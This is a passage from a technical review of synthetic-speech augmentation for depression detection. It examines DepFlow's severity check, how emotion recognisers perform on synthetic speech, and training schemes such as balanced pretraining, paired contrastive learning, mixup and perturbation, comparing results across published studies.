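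Pitch hardly changes, even though *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* lists lower or less variable pitch among the most common findings in depression. Adding many "depressed" clips with ordinary pitch could teach a detector to give less weight to a real sign of depression.

### What the encoder's embedding still contains

The value of the severity check also depends on how well the encoder measures depression. Its ROC-AUC is 0.693, which means that a simple classifier using the embedding scores a depressed person's recording above a healthy person's in 69.3% of pairs. It therefore ranks about three pairs in ten wrongly, although Li and colleagues call the result "robust".

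The reported equal error rate for speaker information is 0.355. This means that if a system used the embeddings to decide whether two recordings came from the same person, with its threshold set to make the two error rates equal, it would wrongly accept 35.5% of pairs from different people and wrongly reject 35.5% of pairs from the same person. Both rates would be 50% if the embeddings contained no speaker information. The average cosine similarity is also 0.27 higher between embeddings from the same person than between embeddings from different people. With no speaker information, this gap would be zero.

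Some of the remaining speaker information is unavoidable, because each participant has only one severity score. But a severity signal with an AUC of only 0.693 would by itself give an equal error rate of about 0.48, assuming a single, normally distributed score per utterance. Most of the remaining speaker information must therefore be about something other than severity.

For the words, a linear formula using the embedding's 32 numbers explains 21% of the variance in averaged HuBERT features (R² = 0.21). These features also reflect the speaker and the recording conditions, so the words may account for less than 21%. But a linear formula can miss information that a neural network could use. Trying to predict the sentence's sentiment from the embedding would have been a more direct test.

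It's also unclear how much the adversarial training helped, because Li and colleagues don't report these figures for an encoder trained without it.

### The encoder judges its own output

The severity check is circular. The generator uses the encoder's embeddings to set how depressed the speech should sound, and the same encoder then measures how depressed it does sound. If the encoder has learned the wrong cues for depression, the check can't reveal it.

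Suppose the severely depressed participants happened to be recorded on days when the air conditioning was loud. The encoder could learn to associate the hum with severity, and the generator would learn to add hum at the severe setting. The encoder would then rank the clips perfectly, although none of the voices sounded any more depressed.

The concordance of 0.744 shows that the generator responds to the severity setting, since a generator that ignored it would score about 0.5, but not that a person would notice any depression in the clips. The encoder orders the synthetic clips somewhat better than it separates real depressed people from healthy ones. That may be because comparing versions of the same sentence is easier, or because the generator exaggerates the features the encoder responds to.

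Training a generator to score well with an automatic judge makes the problem worse. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an emotional TTS system trained with an emotion recogniser as its reward. The system learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh plosives that earned high scores. Twenty listeners rated its naturalness 3.61 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for a version trained by ordinary fine-tuning, though the confidence intervals overlap. They rated its emotion slightly higher than the fine-tuned version's, 3.65 against 3.52. Using a recogniser that was harder to exploit raised the ratings to 3.81 for naturalness and 3.78 for emotion.

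DepFlow's training doesn't reward a high score from the encoder, so the model is less likely to learn such tricks. But a developer who tried many versions and kept the one with the best concordance would be selecting for them. A detector trained on a different depression corpus would provide a more independent check. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the severity scale against clinicians' ratings, and they leave listening studies to future work.

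### When the intended severity isn't audible

If a clip labelled "depressed" sounds healthy, its label is wrong for a detector meant to judge the voice. Suppose a developer adds 100 depressed and 100 healthy clips, all with cheerful words, but a third of the depressed ones sound healthy. About 133 clips then have a healthy-sounding voice and cheerful words, and a quarter of those are labelled "depressed". A detector that learned these proportions would estimate a 25% chance of depression for a healthy person who uses cheerful words.

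If the severity weren't audible in any of the clips, the detector couldn't use the sound of depression to separate the two classes. It could still reduce its loss by memorising who was speaking, because all of a participant's clips have the same label. CDoA makes this easier because it contains many clips of each severely depressed participant.

Real recordings have noisy labels too, since a depressed person doesn't sound depressed in every utterance. Synthetic clips do harm mainly if their labels are noisier than those of the real recordings or if their errors follow a pattern, for example if the voice sounds happier whenever the words are cheerful.

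### Emotion recognisers on synthetic speech

An existing emotion recogniser might seem a good way out of the circle. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, tested whether such recognisers work on synthetic speech. They transcribed human recordings and had speech generators read the same sentences with a chosen emotion. Four annotators removed clips in which the emotion wasn't clear. The researchers then fine-tuned the recogniser Emotion2vec on either human or synthetic speech and tested it on both:

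| Training speech | Human TESS | Synthetic TESS | Human IEMOCAP | Synthetic IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.64% | 15.31% | 71.28% | 49.58% |
| Synthetic | 15.00% | 91.84% | 55.67% | 89.20% |

TESS has seven emotions and IEMOCAP has four, so the 15% on TESS is about what guessing would give. The results for sadness are especially discouraging for anyone checking depressed voices. The recogniser trained on human speech identified 76% of the sad human clips in IEMOCAP but only 25% of the sad synthetic ones, and it identified none of the sad synthetic clips in TESS.

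The fall from 99.64% to 15.31% probably exaggerates the problem. TESS contains just two actresses reading very similar sentences, so a recogniser trained on them can score almost perfectly without learning much that applies to other voices. The 22-point fall on IEMOCAP is probably more representative. C2SER, another recogniser, dropped only from 78.64% on human IEMOCAP to 74.24% on the synthetic version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 65.10% to 72.02%. Gemini may have relied on the words, though, since it scored only 22% on human TESS, where the words don't help.

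To find the cause, Ge and colleagues tested CosyVoice 2 stage by stage. Its language model predicts a sequence of speech tokens from the text, and then a flow-matching stage and a vocoder turn the tokens into sound. Emotion2vec's accuracy in this test was 83.93% on the real recordings, 82.43% when only the vocoder had rebuilt the sound, and 84.07% when the flow-matching stage and vocoder had rebuilt it from the real recording's tokens. When the language model predicted the tokens from text, accuracy fell to 34.57%, or about 50% after the annotators had removed unclear clips.

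Ge and colleagues conclude that token prediction causes most of the mismatch. DepFlow doesn't predict tokens, so its speech may be easier for recognisers. But the language model that predicts CosyVoice 2's tokens also determines how it delivers the sentence, whereas tokens taken from a real recording preserve a human delivery. If the mismatch comes from synthetic delivery, DepFlow could have the same problem.

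A low score from an emotion recogniser is therefore weak evidence that a synthetic clip lacks the intended emotion, and a filter based on it could discard good clips. Ge and colleagues also found no strong link between how often people heard a clear emotion in a generator's clips and how accurately the recogniser classified them, so these scores aren't a reliable way to rank generators either. Training the recogniser on checked clips from the same generators made it much more accurate, but the improvement didn't carry over well to new material. A developer who wants an automatic check should probably calibrate it on clips from their own generator that people have rated.

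Another common method compares the emotion embedding of a synthetic clip with that of a reference recording. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The False Resonance*, tested this with sets of three recordings by one speaker: a reference, a candidate with the same emotion, and a candidate with only the same words. On CREMA-D, a corpus of acted speech, the emotion2vec embedding of the reference was closer to that of the candidate with the same emotion in just 3.38% of cases, and closer to that of the candidate with the same words in the rest. This makes the method especially unsuitable for checking conflict examples, where the voice and the words express different emotions.

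General quality scores don't help much either. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with three linguists on synthetic clips, including sad sentences in a euphoric voice. None of the four quality predictors tested detected the mismatches reliably. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected them moderately well when asked about emotion alone, with a correlation of 0.30 from the audio and 0.46 with a transcript. These results come from only 46 clips. The linguists' scheme also counts a mismatch between voice and words as an error, so a successful conflict example should fail it.

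### Listening tests

People remain the best check, but how they are asked matters. For the conflict benchmark by Peng and colleagues, twelve raters removed clips in which the meaning of the words overshadowed the tone. Ge and colleagues told their annotators the target emotion and asked whether the clip clearly expressed it. Knowing the intended answer probably makes raters more lenient. Corrêa and colleagues had listeners name the emotion themselves, and their answers often differed from the intended emotion.

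*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) used a stricter procedure, in which five listeners heard the clips in random order without knowing the intended labels. For each scenario, they judged both an emotional version and a matched neutral one. The neutral clips show how often listeners report an emotion that wasn't intended.

The same design would suit DepFlow. Clinicians could hear unlabeled healthy and severe versions of 50 sentences and choose the version of each that sounded more depressed. A clinician who guessed would get about 25 right, and 35 would be good evidence that the difference is audible. Half of the sentences should be cheerful, to test whether the voice still sounds depressed when the words don't. The clinicians should also rate some real recordings from the corpus. If they can't tell which of those come from depressed people, a failure on the synthetic clips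 would be only weak evidence against the generator.

Listeners are less useful for finding unintended changes, since a detector can pick up artefacts that people don't notice. Ge and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Emotion2vec's embeddings that distinguished human from synthetic speech with 99.81% accuracy. It identified the vocoder with 96.25% accuracy but the emotion with only 59.86%. Such artefacts don't predict the label if synthetic speech is equally common in both classes and comes from the same generator. Even then, an artefact that appears only at the severe setting still predicts the label.

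### What filtering gained

Checking every clip also lets researchers discard the bad ones. Wu and Lee tested this in work aimed at making speech recognition more accurate on emotional speech. They generated 30,000 training clips with each of three TTS systems and applied two filters.

One filter, called "correctness", keeps a clip if the recogniser substitutes more words than it does for the original recording but doesn't add or drop more. Despite its name, it selects clips that are harder to recognise, while excluding those in which the generator probably skipped or repeated words. The other filter keeps clips with strong emotion, defined as estimated arousal, valence or dominance more than one standard deviation from the average. The model that makes these estimates was trained on Chinese podcasts so that it would rely more on the sound of the English clips than on their words.

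They then fine-tuned a small part of Qwen2-Audio, a speech model, on the clips and tested it on real emotional speech. The table shows word error rates on two of the three test sets:

| Fine-tuning data | MSP-Podcast, Test 1 | IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.78% | 9.27% |
| CosyVoice2, unfiltered | 16.85% | 10.44% |
| CosyVoice2, both filters | 16.01% | 9.56% |
| EmoVoice, unfiltered | 22.71% | 13.80% |
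| EmoVoice, both filters | 19.70% | 13.36% |
| MaskGCT, unfiltered | 16.20% | 11.16% |
| MaskGCT, both filters | 15.60% | 8.70% |

On these two sets, unfiltered synthetic speech made the recogniser worse whichever system produced it. Filtering reduced the damage in every case, but only the filtered MaskGCT clips improved on training without synthetic speech, by 0.18 and 0.57 percentage points. Filtering leaves fewer clips, so part of the benefit may come from training on less synthetic speech. Wu and Lee don't report results for a random selection of the same size, which would separate the effect of which clips are kept from the effect of how many.

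Their use of a model trained in another language could be adapted to depression. A depression detector trained on Chinese interviews, for example, would be less able to judge English clips by their words. Developers would still need to test it against listeners' judgments, especially on cheerful sentences, before using it to choose which conflict examples to keep.

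## Training so that the mismatch has an effect

The simplest way to use synthetic clips that have passed their checks is to add them to the real recordings and train as usual. Li and colleagues did this with CDoA, following each detector's original training recipe as closely as they could. However, the detector may learn to fit the conflict examples without using the target attribute, and keep using the shortcut for everything else. If all the conflict examples are synthetic, the easiest way to do this may be to recognise synthetic speech.

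### Synthetic origin as a new cue

In the earlier four-cell example, the developer adds 300 synthetic clips to each of the two rare combinations, which makes the words independent of the label. But the words still predict the label once the clips are separated by origin:

| Clips | Depressed | Healthy | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, negative words | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Real, benign words | 100 | 400 | 20% |
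| Synthetic, negative words | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| Synthetic, benign words | 300 | 0 | 100% |

A detector can predict what the words suggest in real clips and the opposite in synthetic ones. This rule gets 1,400 of the 1,600 clips right, or 87.5%, without using the voice. In use, every recording is real, so the detector would still class the depressed woman who describes a lovely weekend as healthy.

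*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proved that adding synthetic examples can't remove this problem. Whatever the developer adds, 80% of the real clips with negative words still come from depressed speakers, so the label still depends on the combination of the words and whether the clip is real or synthetic. The theorem doesn't show that a network will use that combination. A network can use it only if it recognises synthetic examples, which Ge and colleagues found is easy in speech.

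Qraitem and colleagues' experiments suggest that image classifiers do treat the two sources differently. One of their datasets, SpuCo Animals, has small dogs, big dogs, landbirds and waterbirds, each mostly on one kind of background. They compared two ways of mixing real and synthetic images with a two-stage method of their own. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over four strengths of correlation:

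| Training | Real test images | Synthetic test images |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, synthetic images fill the rare groups | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Mixed, synthetic images equally common in all groups | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Synthetic images first, then real ones | 72.6% | 89.2% |

The middle row is what we would expect if the network relied on the animal in synthetic images and on the background in real ones. Some of the 32-point gap in that row must have other causes, since the two-stage method also has a gap, of about 17 points. Both mixtures still did much better than training on real images alone, which gave 30.6%.

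The theorem covers only adding examples, so a developer can avoid its limit by also weighting them. In the four-cell example, the developer can reweight the real clips as before and add equal numbers of synthetic clips to all four cells. The label is then independent of the combination of words and origin. This requires synthetic congruent clips as well as synthetic conflict clips.

Qraitem and colleagues tried corrections of this kind, treating each combination of cue and origin as a separate group. This raised the average worst-group accuracy of one mixing scheme across three datasets from 52.6% to 69.0%. That is fairly close to their two-stage method, which reached 70.3% with ordinary training and about three points more with a correction for the cue.

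CDoA has less of this problem than the four-cell example because both classes contain synthetic speech with benign words, so a synthetic voice alone is not a sign of depression. But a detector that treated real and synthetic speech separately would learn how to use the words in real speech only from the real clips, where CDoA leaves the correlation unchanged.

### Can training hide the origin?

Gradient reversal, which DepFlow's encoder uses against speaker identity, could also remove information about the origin of the speech. Ge and colleagues tried this with an emotion classifier trained on human and synthetic speech. They tested it on new synthetic versions of CREMA-D, a corpus that the training data included only as human recordings. When the synthesisers had been used for other training material, reversal raised accuracy from 32.8% to 47.3%. With unfamiliar synthesisers, accuracy changed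 little, from 49.4% to 50.2%, and on the human recordings it fell from 78.4% to 72.1%.

Ge and colleagues conclude that reversal doesn't improve generalisation. That is fair for unfamiliar synthesisers, but the 14-point gain is encouraging for a developer who uses one generator and needs the detector to ignore only that generator's artefacts. The loss on human speech is a bigger worry, since that is what the detector will be used on.

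*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for images that uses a record of which pixels the generator changed. The method computes how sensitive the score for the correct class is to each pixel and penalises any sensitivity to the changed ones. If the generator replaced only the background, this penalises reliance on both the background and its artefacts. The researchers present the method as suitable for any type of data in which the irrelevant regions are known. In speech, the words and the voice occupy the same stretch of sound, so no such region exists.

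*ZeSTA* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It trains a speech synthesiser with a "real" or "synthetic" label on every example, then always uses the "real" label when generating speech. This makes sense when the speech should sound real. In a depression detector trained on the mixture in the first table, such labels would make the shortcut easier to learn, because the detector would no longer have to infer which examples are synthetic.

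### Pretraining on synthetic data

The method in *From Fake to Real* uses synthetic and real images in separate training stages. The developer first generates the same number of images for every combination of class and cue, and trains a network on these alone. All the images are synthetic and the cue is balanced, so neither the cue nor the origin helps to predict the label. The developer then fine-tunes the network on the real images to adapt it to how they look.

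The order of the two stages matters. On SpuCo Animals, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with the synthetic stage first, 59.6% with the real stage first, and 51.2% with the synthetic stage alone. Balancing the synthetic images also matters. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to detect smiling and the spurious cue was gender, accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images, 69.6% after pretraining on synthetic images with the same bias as the real ones, and 82.3% after pretraining on balanced ones. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from something other than breaking the correlation.

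The second stage is the weak point, because the real images still contain the correlation and the network can relearn it. Qraitem and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each dataset and strength of correlation. Some of the rates they list are as low as 10⁻⁹, which would leave the network almost unchanged. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reduce this risk by freezing everything except the final layer during the second stage. The final layer can still use the cue if the frozen features contain it, but the network can't learn new features for it.

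Basu and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, often generated water behind a waterbird when they had asked for land. Such errors in the first stage would leave the pretraining set unbalanced, so the researchers adapted the generator to each group of training images and filtered its output.

Some researchers use the synthetic data last. *AIM-Fair* (2025) starts from a biased model trained on real images and fine-tunes selected parameters on balanced synthetic images. This preserved accuracy better than fine-tuning all the parameters. Luo and colleagues also use generated images for a reweighting step in SAGE.

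A recent medical study compares pooling with pretraining. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 in slices of chest CT scans. They scored each of ten groups, defined by sex and age, with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing:

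| Training data | Mean of groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 synthetic slices, pooled | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

A classifier trained on the same 40,000 synthetic slices pooled with only 500 real ones did worse than one trained on the full real set. With so little real data, the choice between pooling and pretraining made a large difference.

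Ibrahim and colleagues are too generous in describing the result as a hundredfold gain in real-data efficiency, because they trained the generator on another 62,829 real slices. The test images also appear to come from the same pool. If so, the synthetic slices carried information about the test patients into training. Pooling had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two schedules is more trustworthy than the comparison with real data alone. The study also deals with under-represented groups, a problem related to but not quite the same as a cue that predicts the label.

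For depression, the first stage would need synthetic speech in all four combinations of voice and words, including the healthy voices with gloomy words that CDoA seems to lack. The second stage would probably have to contribute more than it does for images, because the emotion recogniser that Ge and colleagues trained on synthetic speech did poorly on human recordings.

### Training on pairs that differ only in the cue

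Pretraining on balanced data makes the cue useless for predicting the label, but the loss does not directly penalise the network for representing it. A developer can add that penalty by generating several versions of the same example with different cues and training the network to represent them similarly.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) does this with the Waterbirds images. One network locates the bird and another traces its outline. A generator then fills in a new background from a text description, and the researchers paste the original bird back on top. Each bird gets four new backgrounds: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest.

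In each training step, the method picks two versions of every bird in the batch. An encoder and a small extra network turn each image m into a list of 128 numbers, z_m. If p is the other version of the same bird, the loss for image m is

ℓ_m = −log [ exp(sim(z_m, z_p)/τ) / Σ_{n≠m} exp(sim(z_m, z_n)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction, and τ is a constant, set to 0.2 in these experiments. The sum runs over all the other images in the batch. The loss is low when an image is much more similar to the other version of the same bird than to any other bird.

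Suppose a batch contains images of a gull and a sparrow, each shown once on a lake and once in a forest. An encoder that mainly represents the background might give the gull on the lake a similarity of 0.8 to the sparrow on the lake, 0.2 to the gull in the forest and 0.1 to the sparrow in the forest. The loss is then about 3.08. If the encoder mainly represents the bird instead, and the 0.8 and 0.2 are swapped, the loss is about 0.08. The loss uses no labels. Every background in this stage is synthetic, so the encoder can't lower the loss by telling real backgrounds from synthetic ones.

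The pressure is weaker than it could be. If the method picks two of the four backgrounds at random, a third of the pairs will combine two water scenes or two land scenes. In those pairs, telling water from land still helps find the match. Always pairing water with land would fix this.

After ten epochs of this training, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on the labels, with two epochs of group-balanced training followed by group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM. Without the paired stage, but with the same generated images, it was 89.6%. Two other changes lowered it further, to 87.7% without the two group-balanced epochs and to 85.8% when the early layers learned as fast as the later ones.

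Simpler methods come very close. In the same comparison, group DRO without any generated images reached 91.6%, and deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the final layer on a small balanced set of real images, reached 92.3%. The differences are smaller than or similar to the variation between runs. Both ERM and group DRO did better here than in the original Waterbirds paper. The results favor pairs more on MetaShift, where most training cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. There the method reached 81.7%, compared with 78.3% for the best competing method and 67.1% for group DRO.

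Oddly, the generated images without pairing gave a lower score than group DRO without them. One possible reason is an error in the group labels. Yadav and colleagues write that each new image takes its background label from the text description. But in their table of image counts, every group is five times its original size, as if a landbird moved from a forest to a lake still counted as a landbird on land. If group DRO used those labels, half of the generated images were in the wrong group.

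### A cleaner test of pairing

*Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of pairing real images with generated ones. The spurious cue was the scanner that took an X-ray or mammogram. A generator produced a version of each image as if a different scanner had taken it. The researchers trained one encoder on real and generated images as matched pairs, and another on the same images with each treated as unrelated to the rest.

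They then tried to identify the scanner from the encoders' features for mammograms. Balanced accuracy was 85% for an encoder trained without generated images, 87% with unpaired ones and 68% with pairs. So the generated images reduced the scanner information only when the training objective linked them to the originals, and even then much of it remained.

Pairing also gave more consistent gains in diagnosis, especially for rare scanners. On mammograms from an outside hospital dataset, it improved ROC-AUC by 4 to 6 points over standard training with roughly 560 to 1,120 labelled images, but the advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. Pairing helped even though a scanner classifier matched the generated mammograms to the intended scanner only 77% of the time. Both results are encouraging for depression research, which has few labels and imperfect generators.

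A pair for depression could be one participant's voice saying "I had a lovely weekend" and then "I had a lousy weekend" at the same severity setting. The two clips share a speaker as well as a severity setting, and most of the other clips in the batch come from other people. An encoder could therefore match the pairs perfectly by recognising speakers, without learning anything about depression.

### Making the attribute necessary

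The speaker problem is an instance of a general rule. Training favors whatever reduces the loss, so it doesn't push a network to learn an attribute if the network can solve the task without it. The network can fail to learn the attribute even when it is present in every example and named in the captions.

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) demonstrates this with an audio model. The model is trained to assign each clip a higher similarity to its own caption than to the captions of other clips. Tonmoy tested it, without task-specific training, on recognising 35 spoken keywords and on recognising emotions in RAVDESS, a corpus of acted speech. Both tests compared each recording with the names of the possible answers.

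Adding a large amount of speech captioned with its words raised keyword accuracy from 0.133 to 0.894 but lowered emotion accuracy from 0.348 to 0.211. To match a recording of the word "seven" with its caption, the model needs to identify the word but not the speaker's tone.

Tonmoy then trained this weakened model further on two collections. CREMA-D has 7,442 clips in which 91 actors speak twelve fixed sentences with six emotions. The words identify the sentence but not the emotion, so the model has to use the voice to determine the emotion. The other collection has 29,428 clips from general sound libraries, chosen because their captions mention vocal emotion or sounds such as laughter. A typical caption is "a man yelling, ducks nearby", which the model can match by detecting the ducks.

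| Further training | Distinct captions | Keyword accuracy | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.894 | 0.211 |
| CREMA-D | 374 | 0.845 | 0.508 |
| Sound-library clips | 25,392 | 0.929 | 0.210 |
| Same clips, captions giving only the emotion | 16 | 0.903 | 0.310 |

Training on CREMA-D more than doubled emotion accuracy, while training on four times as many clips with emotion in their captions did not change it. The model went through each collection the same number of times. But the comparison favored CREMA-D, because both it and the test set, RAVDESS, consist of actors repeating fixed sentences in different emotions. Each result also comes from a single run.

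The last row is better evidence because it uses the same audio as the row above. Tonmoy replaced the detailed captions with 16 generic ones, such as "Speech with an angry tone, spoken by a person", so details such as ducks no longer helped to find the right caption. Emotion accuracy averaged 0.310 over three runs, compared with 0.221 for matching runs with the original captions, a recovery of 8.9 points. On IEMOCAP, which is less tightly scripted, the gain was only about 2 points.

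Making the captions more alike wasn't enough to improve emotion accuracy. When Tonmoy grouped clips with similar scenes into the same batch, the captions became harder to tell apart, but accuracy was 0.222, slightly below the 0.231 of random grouping. The scenes apparently still differed enough for the model to tell the captions apart without using emotion.

Besides changing the structure of the collection, the new captions turned the task into something close to ordinary emotion classification, as Tonmoy acknowledges, and their wording may also be closer to the test answers. Still, the original captions contained the same emotion words and had no effect. All of this work used only recordings, so it provides evidence about how to arrange a training set but can't show whether synthetic voices would work as well as actors.

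Actors can record the same sentence in six emotions, but a depressed patient can't record it again as a healthy person. A speech generator with a severity control could, in principle, produce the same sentence at different levels of depression. Li and colleagues made clips like this to check DepFlow, but didn't use them for training.

If a detector were trained to distinguish the healthy and severe versions of one sentence by one speaker, neither the words nor the speaker would help it. The same clips could also fix the paired method. If the batch contains the lovely-weekend clip at both the severe and healthy settings, recognising the speaker is no longer enough to identify the right match for the lousy-weekend clip. The two versions would have to differ only in severity, because the network could otherwise learn to detect any hum or filtering that came with the setting just as well as a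 depressed voice.

Tonmoy also suspects that a controlled collection may lose its effect when a developer mixes it with a large, varied one, though he didn't test this. In a mixed batch, the model compares a clip from CREMA-D mostly with captions about things like ducks and traffic, so it can again pick the right caption without using the emotion. Keeping the controlled clips in separate batches would be a simple precaution.

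### Choosing an approach

A developer should first select or weight the real recordings so that the cue is independent of the label, and train on those alone. In Waterbirds, methods that use only real images came within a point of the best result, and in DAIC-WOZ the real utterances are plentiful enough to balance sentiment. If real conflict examples are too scarce for this, the choice depends on what the generator can reliably hold constant:

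1. If it can produce all four combinations of voice and words, but the voice varies from clip to clip, pretrain on a balanced synthetic set and fine-tune gently on real recordings.
2. If it can keep one voice constant while the words change, train on pairs, and include other clips of the same speaker at different severities in the batch if the generator can make them.
3. If it can audibly change the severity while the speaker and sentence stay the same, train on the contrasting versions of each sentence, in separate batches from the ordinary recordings.

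DepFlow offers all three controls, but without listening tests it's unclear whether the third works well enough. Whichever method developers choose, they should keep some real conflict recordings out of training, measure accuracy on them after each epoch, and stop fine-tuning if the shortcut returns.

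## Comparing the method with generic perturbation and other baselines

Synthesising conflict examples takes far more work than the usual ways of augmenting a small speech corpus, so it is worth doing only if it works better. Most developers use generic perturbation, which alters existing recordings without regard to the correlated cue. This can make a detector more accurate, but it usually leaves the correlation between the words and the label intact.

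### Four cheap ways to alter a recording

Each time the detector trains on a clip, SpecAugment blanks out random blocks of frequency bands and stretches of time in the clip's spectrogram, and slightly warps the rest. The detector therefore can't depend on any one part of the clip.

Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed a gentler method, *FrAUG*, for detecting depression. They wanted to leave the speech itself unchanged, because pitch and speaking rate can be signs of depression, so they varied how the spectrogram is made. Software makes a spectrogram by cutting the sound into short overlapping frames and measuring the frequencies in each. Longer frames separate neighbouring frequencies better but locate sounds less precisely in time. DepAudioNet, a small depression detector, normally uses 64-millisecond frames that start 32 milliseconds apart. The best version of FrAUG adds copies of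 the same recordings with frames of 128 milliseconds and with smaller steps between frames.

Mixup blends two training examples, x₁ and x₂, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y′ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the first speaker is depressed, the second is healthy, and λ is 0.7, the new example is labeled 70% depressed. Li and colleagues object that clinical labels don't mix linearly, so the blend may not resemble any real patient.

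Adding noise is the simplest method. Ravi and colleagues took sounds at random from a noise library and added them at four levels, the loudest of which was as loud as the speech. They compared this and three other perturbations with FrAUG by training DepAudioNet on DAIC-WOZ:

| Augmentation | Validation F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | 0.382 |
| Added noise | 0.579 | 0.477 |
| Simulated change of vocal tract length | 0.630 | 0.462 |
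| Changed speed | 0.639 | 0.431 |
| Changed pitch | 0.648 | 0.431 |
| FrAUG | 0.656 | 0.479 |

All five methods improved the test score, even the changes to speed and pitch that might have erased signs of depression. Their ranking is much less reliable. Noise came last on the validation set but nearly tied with FrAUG on the test set, which suggests that both sets are too small to separate the methods. FrAUG also raised the test F1 of a different detector from 0.654 to 0.739 on CONVERGE, a corpus of Mandarin speech from nearly 8,000 women. That result is more convincing because the test set has about 1,600 people.

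### Why the link survives

In the earlier four-cell example, 400 of the 500 depressed clips have negative words, compared with 100 of the 500 healthy ones. If a developer adds four altered copies of every clip, there are 2,000 depressed clips and 500 healthy clips with negative words, so 80% of the clips with negative words still come from depressed speakers. A mask may hide the word "lovely" in one copy, but it also hides the voice at that moment, and the next copy probably leaves the word audible.

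Mixup changes the labels as well as the sound, so its effect is less obvious. Suppose the label and the cue are each coded as 0 or 1, and the developer mixes random pairs. For any given λ, mixing multiplies the covariance of label and cue by λ² + (1 − λ)², and both variances by the same factor. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so the factor cancels out. In the four-cell example, the correlation is 0.6 both before and after mixing.

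Experiments with images gave similar results. *Just Mix Once* (2022) reports that ordinary mixup did not improve worst-group accuracy on bird photographs, and *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) finds that ordinary mixup did worse than plain ERM on Waterbirds.

Mixup can weaken the correlation if the developer chooses which pairs of examples to blend. The method in *Just Mix Once* blends common examples with rare ones of the same class, and it achieved much higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary mixup. Applied to speech, it would blend two clips from the depressed class, one with negative words and one with benign words. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) gives a theoretical argument that choosing the pairs reduces worst-group error.

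However, the blending itself may contribute little. On Waterbirds, *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* compared several rules for choosing which pairs to blend against simple resampling, which makes every combination of bird and background equally common. The best rule did no better than the best resampling. Choosing pairs had changed how often the network saw each combination, and that was enough to explain the gain.

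### When noise does remove a cue

Perturbation can break a shortcut if it overwrites the cue. In *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models*, Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues (2021) trained a speech recogniser on clean speech from one high-quality microphone and tested it on noisy speech and on recordings from other microphones. A recogniser trained this way can learn to depend on the sound of that one microphone.

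To prevent this, they added altered copies of the training recordings. One alteration kept only a band of frequencies and replaced the rest with white noise, because microphones differ mostly at the low and high ends. Others removed narrow bands, added low-frequency noise or simulated room echo. With all four alterations, the word error rate fell from 26.98% to 10.26%.

The band filter, which targeted the frequencies where the cue was, helped most with unfamiliar microphones. In a version that also included copies with plain white noise, removing the band filter raised the error rate on clean speech recorded with other microphones from 7.79% to 12.29%. The plain white noise didn't help, and removing it slightly reduced the overall error rate, from 10.55% to 10.26%.

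The same approach would make sense for a depression corpus in which one clinic had recorded most of the patients with its own equipment. Words are harder to overwrite without damaging the voice. A filter that removes everything above a few hundred hertz makes most speech unintelligible but preserves much of its rhythm and melody. A detector trained and used on filtered speech would have little access to the words, but it would also lose information about voice quality. This would be an easy and informative baseline for DepFlow, but Li and colleagues didn't include one like it.

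### DepFlow's results on three detectors

Li and colleagues tested CDoA with three detectors. DepAudioNet takes a spectrogram as input. NUSD takes a spectrogram and pitch, and has extra parts that suppress information about the speaker's identity. HAREN-CTC takes features from WavLM, the large pretrained speech network that DepFlow's encoder also uses. The table shows macro-F1 on the DAIC-WOZ test set, with what appears to be the standard deviation over repeated training runs in brackets:

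| Augmentation | DepAudioNet | NUSD | HAREN-CTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.482 (0.042) | 0.514 (0.046) | 0.525 (0.035) |
| FrAUG | 0.518 (0.047) | not tested | not tested |
| SpecAugment | not tested | not tested | 0.477 (0.067) |
| Mixup | 0.489 (0.056) | 0.486 (0.052) | 0.526 (0.070) |
| Voice cloning with mismatched words | 0.459 (0.064) | 0.485 (0.038) | 0.510 (0.033) |
| CDoA | 0.526 (0.023) | 0.577 (0.035) | 0.551 (0.028) |

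CDoA has the highest score in every column. Li and colleagues report improvements of 9%, 12% and 5% relative to the scores without augmentation, which correspond to absolute gains of 0.044, 0.063 and 0.026.

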